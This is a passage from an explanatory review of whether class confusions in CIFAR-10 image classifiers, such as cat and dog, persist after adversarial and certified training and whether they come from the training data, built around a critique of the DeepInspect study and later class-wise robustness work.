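# Do class confusions in image classifiers survive adversarial training, and do they come from the training data?

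## Class confusions and training against small perturbations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to do this from pictures that people have labelled. A class confusion is a pair of classes that a classifier mistakes for each other much more often than it does other pairs. For example, a network that misclassifies a photograph of a cat is far more likely to label it "dog" than "truck". A second network trained separately on the same pictures tends to make the same kinds of mistakes.

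A better-known weakness of neural networks is that someone who knows a network's inner workings can change its answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Several methods of robust training give real but partial protection against such changes. In *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019) concluded that these methods do not also remove class confusions. Using their testing tool, DeepInspect, they found the same three confused pairs (cat and dog, bird and deer, automobile and truck) in each of three robustly trained networks. They inferred that the confusions are "tied to the training data", are unrelated to small adversarial changes, and need a different remedy. Judging that inference requires a precise definition of a confusion and a precise account of what robust training does to a network.

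### From scores to a confusion matrix

An image classifier computes a score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. The label is the class with the highest probability. Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and −1.0 for truck. The probabilities are about 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, so the label is cat. The label would change if the dog score rose by more than 0.5 or the truck score rose by more than 3.

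A confusion matrix shows which classes a network mistakes for which, while accuracy gives only the share of test pictures that get the right label. The matrix has one row per true class and one column per predicted class, and each cell counts the pictures of the row's class that the network assigned to the column's class. Correct answers are on the diagonal. The invented matrices below are for two networks, A and B, each tested on 100 pictures per class.

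| True class | A: cat | A: dog | A: truck | B: cat | B: dog | B: truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80 | 18 | 2 | 85 | 8 | 7 |
| Dog | 18 | 80 | 2 | 7 | 85 | 8 |
| Truck | 2 | 2 | 96 | 7 | 7 | 86 |

Both networks label 256 of the 300 pictures correctly (85.3%), but 36 of A's 44 mistakes are between cat and dog, while B's mistakes fall almost evenly across the three pairs. A would therefore be much better for telling animals from trucks, and B would be better for telling cats from dogs.

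Tian and colleagues count a pair of classes as confused if the average of its two error rates (for example, the share of cats labelled dog and the share of dogs labelled cat) is more than one standard deviation above the mean for all pairs. Network A's average for cat and dog is 0.18, against 0.02 for its other pairs, so the rule marks it as confused. The rule marks no pairs for network B. Because the rule is relative to the network under test, a pair can stay marked while its error rate halves or doubles, provided the rates of the other pairs change with it.

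Most of the research on this question uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Four are means of transport (airplane, automobile, ship, truck) and six are animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse). Of the 45 possible pairs of classes, 21 consist of two means of transport or two animals, including all three pairs that DeepInspect found. Every class has the same number of training pictures, so the confusions can't be explained by networks favouring a more common class. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, published a CIFAR-10 confusion matrix and found it highly symmetric, meaning that if a network often labels cats as dogs, it labels dogs as cats about as often.

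### Training against the worst small change

The size of a perturbation is usually measured by its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value in the picture. A norm-bounded perturbation is one whose size does not exceed a limit, ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 means that every red, green and blue value may change by at most 8 in either direction. A network's clean error is the share of unaltered test pictures that it misclassifies. Its robust error is the share of test pictures that it misclassifies under at least one perturbation within the limit. Since the limit also allows no change at all, robust error can never be smaller than clean error.

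Standard training adjusts a network's parameters θ so as to minimise the average loss L over the training pictures x and their labels y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each picture with the largest loss anywhere in its box, where S stands for the set of allowed changes δ:

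minimise over θ: the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

This is adversarial training. The inner maximum amounts to an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum trains the network against that attack. Finding the exact maximum at every training step would cost far too much, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point in the box. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which shows for each colour value whether raising or lowering it makes the loss larger. It then moves every value by a step of size α in the harmful direction, pulls any value that has left the box back to the edge, and repeats:

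x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the picture, and Π projects the perturbed picture back into the allowed box. For CIFAR-10, training used seven steps of size 2 and let each pixel value change by at most 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. The adversarially trained model had 87.3% accuracy on unperturbed pictures, compared with 95.2% after standard training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

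If the worst loss in a picture's box is small, no allowed change can produce a wrong answer. This guarantee applies only if training achieves that small loss, and on CIFAR-10 it plainly had not. PGD may also miss the worst point in the box. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual pictures, and the losses it reached clustered tightly, which is reassuring but not proof. A PGD test therefore gives only a lower bound on the robust error.

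The same authors trained small networks against PGD, and the networks ended up giving every picture the same label. No perturbation can change the output of such a network, but it also cannot tell any two classes apart.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a training method around this tension. They split robust error into clean error plus boundary error, the share of pictures that the network labels correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. In their toy example, a line is cut into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a stripe of the other class. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere gets half the points wrong but has no boundary error, so its robust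 error is 50%.

Their method, TRADES, sets a weight β between the two parts. In the notation of Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (a different team from DeepInspect's), the quantity to minimise for each picture is:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in the box of KL( f(x), f(x′) )

where f(x) is the network's list of probabilities for picture x, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities departs from another. It is zero when the lists are identical. In one series of CIFAR-10 runs, Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5. Accuracy under attack went up from 26.5% to 50.6%, and accuracy on unperturbed pictures went down from 91.3% to 81.7%.

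The label y appears only in the first term, so one could compute the second on unlabelled pictures, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If a network gives a picture of a cat the probabilities 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat, and gives the same probabilities to every other picture in the box, the second term is zero, even though the network wrongly classifies all of these pictures as dogs.

Certified training does not use an attack. For each picture, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, compute an upper limit on the loss that any perturbation in the box could cause, and train the network to make that limit small. The outputs a network can produce from one box form a set with a complicated shape. The method loosens the description of each unit in the network to get a simpler region that encloses this set, then bounds the worst case over that region. Because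 the region contains every output the network can produce from the box, the limit holds against all attacks within ε, including unknown ones. The region also contains outputs the network cannot produce, so the limit may be too pessimistic.

The loss of accuracy was large, at least in 2018. With ε = 2/255, the best single CIFAR-10 network had a certified robust error of at most 46.1% and a clean error of 31.7%. At 8/255 those figures were 78.2% and 71.3%, where random guessing among ten classes would give 90%. Tian and colleagues took their three robust networks from this branch of the field. A certificate for an individual picture guarantees only that no perturbation within ε will change the network's predicted label. That label may still be wrong, so a cat that the network labels "dog" can have a valid certificate.

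Adversarial training, TRADES and certified training all limit how predictions change near a picture, but none includes a term for telling a particular pair of classes apart. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. A cat picture with probability 0.4 for cat has a loss of 0.92 whether the remaining 0.6 goes entirely to dog or is spread over the nine other classes. If training brought the worst-case loss close to zero on new pictures, class confusions would disappear along with every other error. None of the CIFAR-10 results above comes near that, and the objectives don't determine which pairs of classes the remaining errors involve.

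A confusion matrix can count the labels a network gives to unperturbed pictures or to pictures under attack, as Tian, Kuang and colleagues did for CIFAR-10 and five other datasets. If a network labels a cat correctly until an attack changes the label to dog, the picture counts as correct in the clean matrix and as a confusion in the attacked one. Two studies may therefore disagree about a pair of classes because they used different kinds of matrix.

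### Three claims that can come apart

The DeepInspect conclusion conflates three claims, about persistence, cause and independence. Any one of them could be true without the others.

Persistence means that a network mixes up the same pairs of classes after robust training as after standard training. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that robust classifiers learn fundamentally different features from standard ones, and that these features agree better with human perception. A network that relies on different features might well make different mistakes. A fair test compares the confusion matrices of a standard and a robust network trained on the same pictures. It would count against persistence if the robust network no longer confused cats and dogs more than most other pairs, or if its most frequent confusions were between classes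 that the standard network rarely confused.

One explanation for class confusions is that they originate in the data and labels. The usual argument for this, which Benz and colleagues set out, works by elimination. If networks with different designs and training methods all do badly on the same classes, then design and training have little to do with it, which leaves the dataset. But the networks in such comparisons are also typically all convolutional, meaning they scan a picture with small filters, and all were produced by gradient-based training on a similar loss. "The data" is also a loose term. Cats look like dogs outside CIFAR-10 too, so a confusion that comes from real resemblance should reappear in a new collection of photographs, whereas one that comes from wrong labels or misleading backgrounds should not. Interventions can separate these cases. If a confusion stays the same after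 someone corrects the labels and replaces the pictures of both classes, that particular dataset is not the cause. If it disappears when someone changes only the network's design or its loss, the data cannot be the whole cause.

Tian and colleagues use the word "orthogonal" for the remaining claim, independence. The word cannot literally apply to error counts, because every unperturbed cat that a network calls a dog also adds to the robust error. If it only means that robust training fails to cure confusions, it adds little to persistence. The version worth testing is that class confusions and robustness to small perturbations vary separately. In that case, knowing which classes a network mixes up would not help predict which class an attack will push a picture into, and a larger ε or β would not change the confusions. The invented scores above give some reason to doubt this, since dog needed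 half a point to overtake cat and truck needed three. Further evidence against independence would be that successful attacks on cats mostly ended in "dog", or that the error rate between cat and dog rose faster than that of other pairs as training put more weight on robustness. Persistence could still hold in either case, since robust training might keep the same pairs at the top of the list by making them worse.

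## The DeepInspect experiment on robust models

The DeepInspect conclusion rests on one experiment with three networks. Tian and colleagues designed the tool for people who can look inside a trained network and have plenty of images, but can't build a confusion matrix because the images have no labels. DeepInspect instead looks for pairs of classes that activate nearly the same parts of the network, on the assumption that the network has not learned to tell those classes apart.

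### How DeepInspect flags a pair

A neural network is made up of units called neurons, each of which computes a number from the outputs of earlier units. DeepInspect treats a neuron as active for a picture if that number is above 0.5. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the test pictures through the network and group them by the label the network gives them. A cat that the network calls a dog goes into the dog group.
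2. For each neuron N and each group, work out the share of pictures that activate the neuron. This gives every class a list of probabilities, one per neuron.
3. For every pair of classes a and b, compute the distance between their lists: √( Σ [P(N | a) − P(N | b)]² ), where the sum runs over all neurons.
4. Flag each pair whose distance is more than one standard deviation below the mean for all pairs.

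In an invented network with three neurons, pictures labelled cat activate the neurons with probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, pictures labelled dog with 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and pictures labelled truck with 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The distance is 0.14 between cat and dog, 1.14 between cat and truck, and 1.00 between dog and truck. These distances have a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so the cutoff is 0.76 − 0.44 = 0.32, and DeepInspect flags only the pair cat and dog.

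Earlier testing tools measured the share of a network's neurons that a set of pictures activates. Tian and colleagues found that this share differs little between most classes. In a network trained on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of labelled object, the difference was small or negligible for 78% of class pairs. Two classes can activate equally many neurons without activating the same ones, so DeepInspect keeps a separate probability for each neuron.

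"Neuron" has a loose meaning here. Tian and colleagues list 158 neurons for the smallest robust network, while Wong and colleagues, who designed it, count 6,244 hidden units. Counting each of the network's 48 convolutional filters once and adding 100 ordinary units and the ten class scores gives 158, although each filter produces a number at many positions in the picture.

Tian and colleagues did need labels to check the flags. They computed the real error rates on the test pictures and called a pair truly confused if it met the one-standard-deviation rule described earlier. A flagged pair that is not truly confused is a false alarm. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are truly confused, and recall is the share of truly confused pairs that DeepInspect flags.

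### Twelve confused pairs in three networks

The 2020 conference paper covers eight networks, three of them robust networks for CIFAR-10. An earlier version, by Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Deep Neural Network based Image Classifiers*, covers ten, including a fourth robust network for a different set of pictures. The results for the three CIFAR-10 networks were:

| Robust network | Accuracy | Pairs flagged (of 45) | Truly confused | False alarms | Recall |
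|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 69% | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Large | 73% | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |
| ResNet | 70% | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.0 |

ResNet is a network design in which some connections skip over layers. The recall figures imply that each of the three networks had five truly confused pairs and that DeepInspect found 12 of the 15.

More than half of the flags were false alarms, mostly because the cutoff flagged too many pairs. With only five true confusions to find, ten flags must include at least five false alarms, eight at least three, and seven at least two. DeepInspect reached this minimum for the ResNet, where its eight flags included all five true confusions. The distances also rank the pairs well. The Spearman correlation between distance and real confusion, which would be −1 if closer pairs were always more confused, was −0.86 for the small network and −0.55 for the COCO network.

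The conference paper's abstract gives a much higher average precision for confusions, 72.6%. That number matches the mean for the five networks without robust training when DeepInspect reports only the closest 1% of pairs. The CIFAR-10 networks have no result at that cutoff because 1% of their 45 pairs is less than one pair. Their average precision at the ordinary cutoff was about 49%.

The introduction contains a larger mismatch. Tian and colleagues write there that DeepInspect "finds hundreds of errors" in robust models, and they repeat the claim in a two-page summary for the same conference. But the three networks have only 12 confirmed confusions in total. DeepInspect also searches for what they call bias, where a network confuses class A with class C much more often than it confuses class B with class C. The earlier version lists 19 confirmed cases of bias for the same networks, so the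 total is still only 31.

The likely explanation is the fourth robust network, which classified pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes and 19,900 possible pairs. DeepInspect found 832 truly confused pairs in that network. The sentence about hundreds of errors was correct in the earlier version and seems to have been left in when the Tiny ImageNet network was dropped. The larger number doesn't affect the argument about shared pairs, which concerns only CIFAR-10.

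The number of flags is a poor measure of how badly a network confuses its classes, so the informative part of the result is which pairs were confused. If the 45 distances followed a bell curve, about 16% of them, or seven pairs, would lie more than one standard deviation below the mean. DeepInspect flagged ten, seven and eight. The rule for true confusions is also relative, so a robust network was almost certain to have some confused pairs.

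### Is the overlap a coincidence?

All three networks confuse cat with dog, bird with deer, and automobile with truck. Tian and colleagues inferred that any model trained on the same data may have these confusions, and that developers need another technique to deal with them.

Chance is the first alternative to rule out. Suppose DeepInspect had picked its ten, seven and eight pairs at random, independently for each network. The expected number of pairs on all three lists would be

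45 × (10/45) × (7/45) × (8/45) ≈ 0.28

and three or more shared pairs would turn up about once in 900 trials. Coincidence is a poor explanation if every pair is equally easy to confuse.

But some pairs are easier to confuse than others. Any reasonable network will mistake a truck for an automobile more often than for a frog. If the flags fell at random among the 21 pairs of two animals or two vehicles, we would expect 10 × 7 × 8 / 21², or about 1.3, shared pairs. Three or more would occur in about 9% of trials, which is not very surprising.

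The true confusions are stronger evidence of agreement between the networks than the flags. Tian and colleagues describe the three shared pairs as ones the network is very likely to confuse. If that means all three are true confusions in every network, then the networks share three of their five true confusions. Even if each network's five were drawn at random from only the 21 similar pairs, the expected overlap would be 5 × 5 × 5 / 21², or 0.28, and an overlap of three or more would occur about once in 1,800 trials. So the networks probably agree for a reason more specific than the division between animals and vehicles.

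The three networks share a convolutional design, a robust training method and a set of test pictures, as well as their training pictures. All three could misclassify the same blurry test photograph of a cat that looks like a dog. Real resemblance between the classes could also produce the overlap, and the calculation cannot distinguish between these causes.

Tian and colleagues did not alter the CIFAR-10 training data, so their experiment cannot show how different pictures or labels would have affected the confusions. Later researchers changed training data, and their experiments give much more direct evidence about what causes them.

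### Which kind of robust training?

Tian and colleagues give contradictory descriptions of how the robust networks were trained. They write that the networks were "trained using adversarial images along with regular images", which describes adversarial training. But in the next sentence they attribute the networks to the "provably robust training approach" of Wong and colleagues, which is certified training.

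In the cited work, Wong and colleagues use certified training, which involves no attacked pictures, and they also evaluate without attacks. The DeepInspect result is therefore evidence about certified training. The experiment includes no network trained with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, so extending the result to such networks requires a further assumption.

That assumption is a large one because certified training has a side effect. Wong and colleagues explain that the penalty for possible perturbations also restrains the network's weights, typically so much that many filters and weights become exactly zero, leaving part of the network's capacity unused. Three networks of very different sizes may therefore end up more alike than their designs suggest, and may fail on the same hard pairs because none of them can represent the finer differences. This is a conjecture, but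 it would mean that the training method, which Tian and colleagues leave out of their inference, explains at least part of the overlap.

The strength of the training is also uncertain, since Tian and colleagues do not state ε. Wong and colleagues' own single networks give some indication:

| Network design | Clean accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Clean accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Accuracy in the DeepInspect test |
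|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 61% | 28% | 69% |
| Large | 69% | 19% | 73% |
| ResNet | 68% | 29% | 70% |

None of the accuracies match, but those in the DeepInspect test are far closer to the results for 2/255. The networks were probably trained to withstand changes of about 2 steps in each colour value, a quarter of the limit that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. If so, the experiment tells us little about how stronger robust training affects class confusions.

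Another problem is that DeepInspect groups pictures by predicted label, so with accuracies around 70%, about three in ten pictures are in the wrong group. When a network often labels cats as dogs, many cats contribute to the dog list, which will tend to make the cat and dog lists more similar. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the tool works less well on inaccurate models. The true confusions don't have this problem because they come from the real labels.

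### The missing comparisons

The conference paper included no standard network trained on CIFAR-10, so it can't test whether class confusions persist after adversarial training. Five of its eight networks were standard, but they were trained on other datasets with different classes. The paper does show that robust networks agree with each other.

The gap may matter little for cats and dogs or for automobiles and trucks, which look alike, and few people would doubt that a standard network confuses them too. Birds and deer are a less obvious pair. A standard network might confuse them just as often, perhaps because the animals appear against similar backgrounds, or robust training might have made the network discard some detail that separates them. The DeepInspect results are compatible with both explanations.

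The evidence that confusions are independent of the perturbation and the strength of the training is even weaker. Tian and colleagues measured confusions only on unaltered pictures and did not compare networks trained with different values of ε, so their experiment cannot show that confusions are unrelated to either factor.

The experiment does support a weaker claim, that developers need a separate testing strategy for class-level mistakes. Tian and colleagues argue for this in the introduction to the conference paper, where they use "orthogonal" to describe the tests rather than the errors. This seems right, since all three networks had been through certified training and still had class pairs with unusually high error rates. A developer who checked only the certified robust error would have missed them. But this doesn't show that the two kinds of error have separate causes, or that training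 against one leaves the other unchanged.

### Adding pictures to COCO

Tian and colleagues tried changing training data once, in a small test on COCO. A COCO photograph can have several correct labels, so confusion is defined differently there. The score for a pair is the probability that the network reports both objects when only one is in the picture, averaged over the two objects. After they retrained the network with 105 extra images, the score for baseball bat and baseball glove fell from 0.23 to 0.16, or about 30%.

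This is the only result in the paper where someone changed the data and a confusion changed too, so it is better evidence that the data plays a role than the overlap between the CIFAR-10 networks. Bats and gloves often appear in the same photograph, and a network trained on many such photographs may learn to predict one whenever the other is present. Training on pictures of one without the other would weaken that association.

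However, the result is hard to apply to cats and dogs. Each CIFAR-10 picture has exactly one label, so a network cannot learn from it that two labels go together. The COCO network had also had no robust training, and the test covered only one pair of classes. Even within COCO, extra examples might reduce a confusion that the original training data did not cause. A better test of whether the content of the new pictures caused the drop would compare it with the effect of adding 105 pictures of unrelated objects, over several training runs.

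Tian and colleagues called these results preliminary and left the repair of confusions to future work. A student project from the same year, *Repairing Confusion and Bias Errors for DNN-Based Image Classifiers* (2020), changed the retraining itself to push the network's representations of two confused classes apart.

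## Which confusions remain after adversarial training

Since the DeepInspect experiment, which lacked this comparison, other teams have trained standard and robust networks on the same images and measured each class's error rate. Their numbers mostly agree, but their descriptions seem to conflict because some teams report differences in error rate between classes, while others report which classes have the highest error rates.

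### Error rates before and after

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 once in the standard way and once with PGD adversarial training at ε = 8/255. The table gives each model's clean error on the two classes with the highest error after standard training and the two with the lowest.

| Class | Standard training | Adversarial training | Increase in points | Increase as a factor |
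|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 3.1 |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 2.7 |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Automobile | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The gap between cat and automobile grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points. The ratio between their error rates fell slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7. (The running text of the paper puts the cat error at 32.8%, which would make the gap 26.7 points and the ratio 5.4.)

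The fall in the ratio is too small to be meaningful. The standard network misclassified only 18 of the 1,000 automobiles in CIFAR-10's test set, so sampling error alone could put the true ratio anywhere between about 4 and 10. The direction of the change also depends on the comparison class, since the ratio of cat errors to ship errors rose from 3.2 to 5.4. The order of the four classes clearly stayed the same. Adversarial training multiplied each error rate by about 2 to 3.5, and the cat error rate rose by the most percentage points largely because it was the highest to begin with.

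Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe the disparity as new. They claim in their abstract that it "does not exist in naturally trained models" on clean images, but later concede "slight disparities" there. They put the standard network's errors on clean images at around 7%, give or take 5 points. That range is narrow in percentage points, but its upper end (12%) is six times its lower end (2%).

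Under attack, the disparity between classes appears only after adversarial training. The attack fooled the standard network on every picture, so every class had a robust error of 100%. After adversarial training, the robust error was 82.7% for cats, 66.4% for dogs, 40.8% for ships and 34.3% for automobiles. Xu and colleagues report similar disparities for a larger network, for photographs of house numbers, and for randomized smoothing, a certified method that combines a network's answers on many noisy copies of a picture.

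Benz and colleagues found the same weak classes in standard networks. In their 56-layer ResNet, the accuracy of the worst class was about 9 points below average after standard training and about 30 points below average after adversarial training. The average clean error also rose, from 7.1% to 21.1%, so the worst class had about 2.3 times the average error in the standard network and about 2.4 times in the robust one. The two teams' findings are compatible, because standard networks already had the class pattern and it became much larger in points when adversarial training raised the errors overall.

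Tian, Kuang and colleagues report a larger figure, writing that adversarial training made the variance in accuracy between CIFAR-10 classes 28 times as large (the values they print, 10.75 and 284.43, give a factor of 26). But they compared the standard network's clean accuracy with the robust network's accuracy under attack, so the figure combines the effects of the training and the attack.

With standard training, they found that the gap in clean accuracy between the best and worst class was 10.8 points on CIFAR-10, 30 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 68 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000. Large gaps between classes can therefore arise without adversarial training.

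*Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) compares a 50-layer ResNet trained in the standard way with the same network after further training on adversarial images, using ImageNet. The average error on clean images rose from 20.9% to 32.2%, and the standard deviation between classes rose from 15.7 to 17.8 points. As a fraction of the average error, the standard deviation fell from 0.75 to 0.55.

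Some of this wider spread is expected from the higher error rate alone. If the average error is m, the standard deviation between classes can't exceed √(m(1 − m)), which it reaches when the network gets some classes entirely right and the others entirely wrong. In Amerehi and Healy's experiment, this maximum rose by 15% and the actual spread rose by 14%. Xu and colleagues considered whether the disparity simply follows from lower accuracy, and rejected that explanation based on a mathematical model with two classes. Judging by the ImageNet numbers, however, lower accuracy seems to account for a good part of the effect there.

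### The same weak classes in many networks

If every network had its own weak classes, the agreement between these teams would be a coincidence. Benz and colleagues tested for this with a plan they had set out before running the experiments. For each network they subtracted the average accuracy from the accuracy of each class, which gives a list of deviations. They then compared the lists of two networks, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

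(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if both networks have the same pattern of strong and weak classes, and about 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Using raw accuracies of around 90% instead of deviations would give a value close to 1 for almost any two networks. With deviations, Benz and colleagues report values as low as 0.64, for two networks trained on handwritten digits.

The similarities were much higher for photographs. All pairs of network designs scored above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, above 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) barely changed the CIFAR-10 pattern, with similarities above 0.97.

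Benz and colleagues also describe the patterns of a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet as similar. They compared five adversarially trained ImageNet networks of different designs and found similarities above 0.92, higher overall than those between the standard networks. They suggest that robust networks learn similar features. This fits the earlier conjecture that robust training itself makes networks more alike.

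Tsipras and colleagues argued that robust networks rely on different features from standard ones, which gave a reason to expect different weak classes. Benz and colleagues built one training set of mainly features that a robust network uses and another of mainly features that it ignores. Networks trained on either set had unequal accuracy across classes, and the kind of feature had little influence on the pattern. So a network can rely on different features and still have the same weak classes.

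Classes rank in much the same order of robustness under different attacks. Tian, Kuang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD adversarial training, TRADES and two later variants, MART and HE. They tested each network against five attacks, including one that used perturbations made for a different network and one that relied only on the network's outputs. Automobile was the most robust class and cat the least in all 20 combinations of defence and attack.

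The margin was sometimes tiny. In one test of the TRADES network, with 200 pictures per class, accuracy was 38.5% for cats and 39.0% for birds, a difference of one picture.

Stronger attacks widened the accuracy gap between classes. When PGD replaced a single-step attack on the PGD-trained network, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 25.3% on cats and from 81.2% to 71.6% on automobiles. Tian, Kuang and colleagues think that more cat images than automobile images lie close to a decision boundary, where a stronger attack can still cause a misclassification.

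The more recent *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) covers a wider range of robust networks, 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers from the public leaderboard RobustBench. It gives each picture a score without attacking the network. The score is the network's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in any other class, multiplied by √(π/2), or about 1.25. If the difference is negative, the score is zero. A picture of a cat with confidence 0.7 for cat and 0.5 for dog would score 0.25. The score serves as a lower bound on the size of perturbation needed to change the label.

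Cat had the lowest average score in 13 of the 17 networks and dog in the other four. Automobile had the highest in ten, horse in five and truck in two. Cat and dog were the two lowest classes in 13 networks. Deer scored below dog in the remaining four, which include the two most robust networks.

Shah and colleagues also found that the gap between the best and worst classes tends to be larger in more robust networks. As with the clean errors, the result changes when the gap is measured relative to the average. The network with the highest accuracy under attack scored 0.62 for automobiles and 0.28 for cats, a gap of 0.33 and a ratio of 2.2. A much less robust network scored 0.26 for trucks and 0.02 for dogs, so its gap was smaller but its ratio was about 11. Shah and colleagues computed a Gini coefficient, a standard measure of relative inequality, for each network. The five networks with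 the highest average scores have the five lowest coefficients.

Shah and colleagues infer that class vulnerability is "an intrinsic data property rather than a training artifact". This is another argument by elimination, and it has the same weakness, because the 17 networks share a dataset and a general approach to training. The scores also come from artificially generated pictures and depend on how confident a network tends to be. The scores do show that cats remained a problem as robust accuracy on the leaderboard rose from 66% to 82%.

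The most robust of these networks dates from 2021, and newer comparisons often report only overall accuracy. For example, *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained models on several RobustBench leaderboards with that of standard models, and finds a larger loss than individual papers usually convey. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether such a loss comes from a few classes or from all of them.

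The same limitation applies to work on robust image-text models such as CLIP, which match pictures with written descriptions instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes adversarial training with detailed captions instead of class names, evaluated on 16 datasets. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that brief adversarial training on ImageNet lowered two earlier models' accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, by about 50 and 45 points. Captions might help a model separate cats from dogs because they can mention ears, fur and posture, but testing this would require results for individual classes.

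### Weak classes and confused pairs

A network can have low accuracy on cats without confusing them with dogs. Suppose two networks each label 65% of cats correctly. One labels all the remaining cats as dogs, and the other spreads them evenly over frogs, birds, deer and airplanes. The two networks could have identical class-wise accuracies, with a cosine similarity of 1, even though only the first confuses cats with dogs. Most of the evidence so far concerns weak classes, so it is only indirect evidence that the same pairs of classes stay confused after adversarial training.

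Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024) showed in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis* that the classes a network most often gets wrong can differ from the labels it most often assigns by mistake. They tested adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of several designs, including one based on DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model. For each label, they divided the number of pictures wrongly given that label by the total number of misclassified pictures. On clean pictures, accuracy was lowest for bird, deer and dog, but relatively few misclassified pictures received those labels. The most common wrong labels were cat and airplane. Under a PGD attack, accuracy was lowest for deer, and the networks labelled a large share of the pictures from other classes as cats.

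Oddly, cat was not among the weak classes. Medi and colleagues' unusual definition of class accuracy, which for cat also counts as correct every picture of something else that the network does not label as a cat, can't explain this. The networks wrongly labelled more pictures as cat than as deer, yet cat still had the higher accuracy on this measure, so they must have misclassified fewer cats than deer. That contradicts the findings of Xu, Benz and Shah and their respective colleagues, and the reason isn't clear.

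The weakness of deer under attack is less surprising. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that cat and deer are the most vulnerable classes of an 18-layer ResNet under a 100-step PGD attack.

Confusion matrices give more direct evidence about pairs of classes. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 groups of five, and Benz and colleagues found that most confusions happen within a group. Their network often confused the classes in the group "people" with one another but almost never labelled a person as a reptile.

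Tian, Kuang and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in adversarially trained networks under attack. Their confusion matrices for six datasets were all roughly symmetric, and most errors were between similar classes. In a dataset of house numbers, the network often confused the digits 6 and 8. It almost never confused dogs with trucks in STL-10, another set of photographs of animals and vehicles.

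Standard and robust networks, then, both confuse things that look alike, but persistence needs support from particular pairs. For the three that DeepInspect found, the evidence is uneven:

- **Cat and dog:** This confusion clearly survives. Benz and colleagues single it out in their CIFAR-10 matrix, and dog was also the most common wrong label for clean cats in an adversarially trained network that Tian, Kuang and colleagues tested.
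- **Automobile and truck:** In experiments that removed one class at a time from the training data, Tian, Kuang and colleagues found a close tie between these two classes under attack, and another between airplane and ship.
- **Bird and deer:** Both classes are fairly weak in most robust networks, but class accuracies can't show whether networks confuse them with each other, so this pair remains the least certain of the three.

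The comparison for cats and dogs also uses networks from different teams. It shows that the confusion occurs after both kinds of training, but not how much adversarial training changes its rate.

### Where an attack sends a cat

Independence is easier to test because it requires only one network. Tian, Kuang and colleagues counted the labels that one robust network gave to the 1,000 cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set, with and without an attack. The network's accuracy under attack matches that of their TRADES network.

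The attack was a modified version of PGD called Temperature-PGD. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. If z stands for the scores, p for the probabilities and y for the correct class, this gradient is:

∇L = Σ p(j) · (∇z(j) − ∇z(y)), summed over all wrong classes j

Each wrong class pulls the picture towards itself in proportion to its current probability. With the invented scores used earlier (2.0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and −1.0 for truck), dog pulls about 12 times as hard as truck.

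If a network gives several wrong classes similar probabilities, their pulls can oppose one another and the attack may stall. Temperature-PGD multiplies all scores by a constant before computing the probabilities, which exaggerates their differences. With a constant of 5, the value used against the TRADES network, dog would pull about 270,000 times as hard as truck, so the attack would move almost entirely toward the most likely wrong class.

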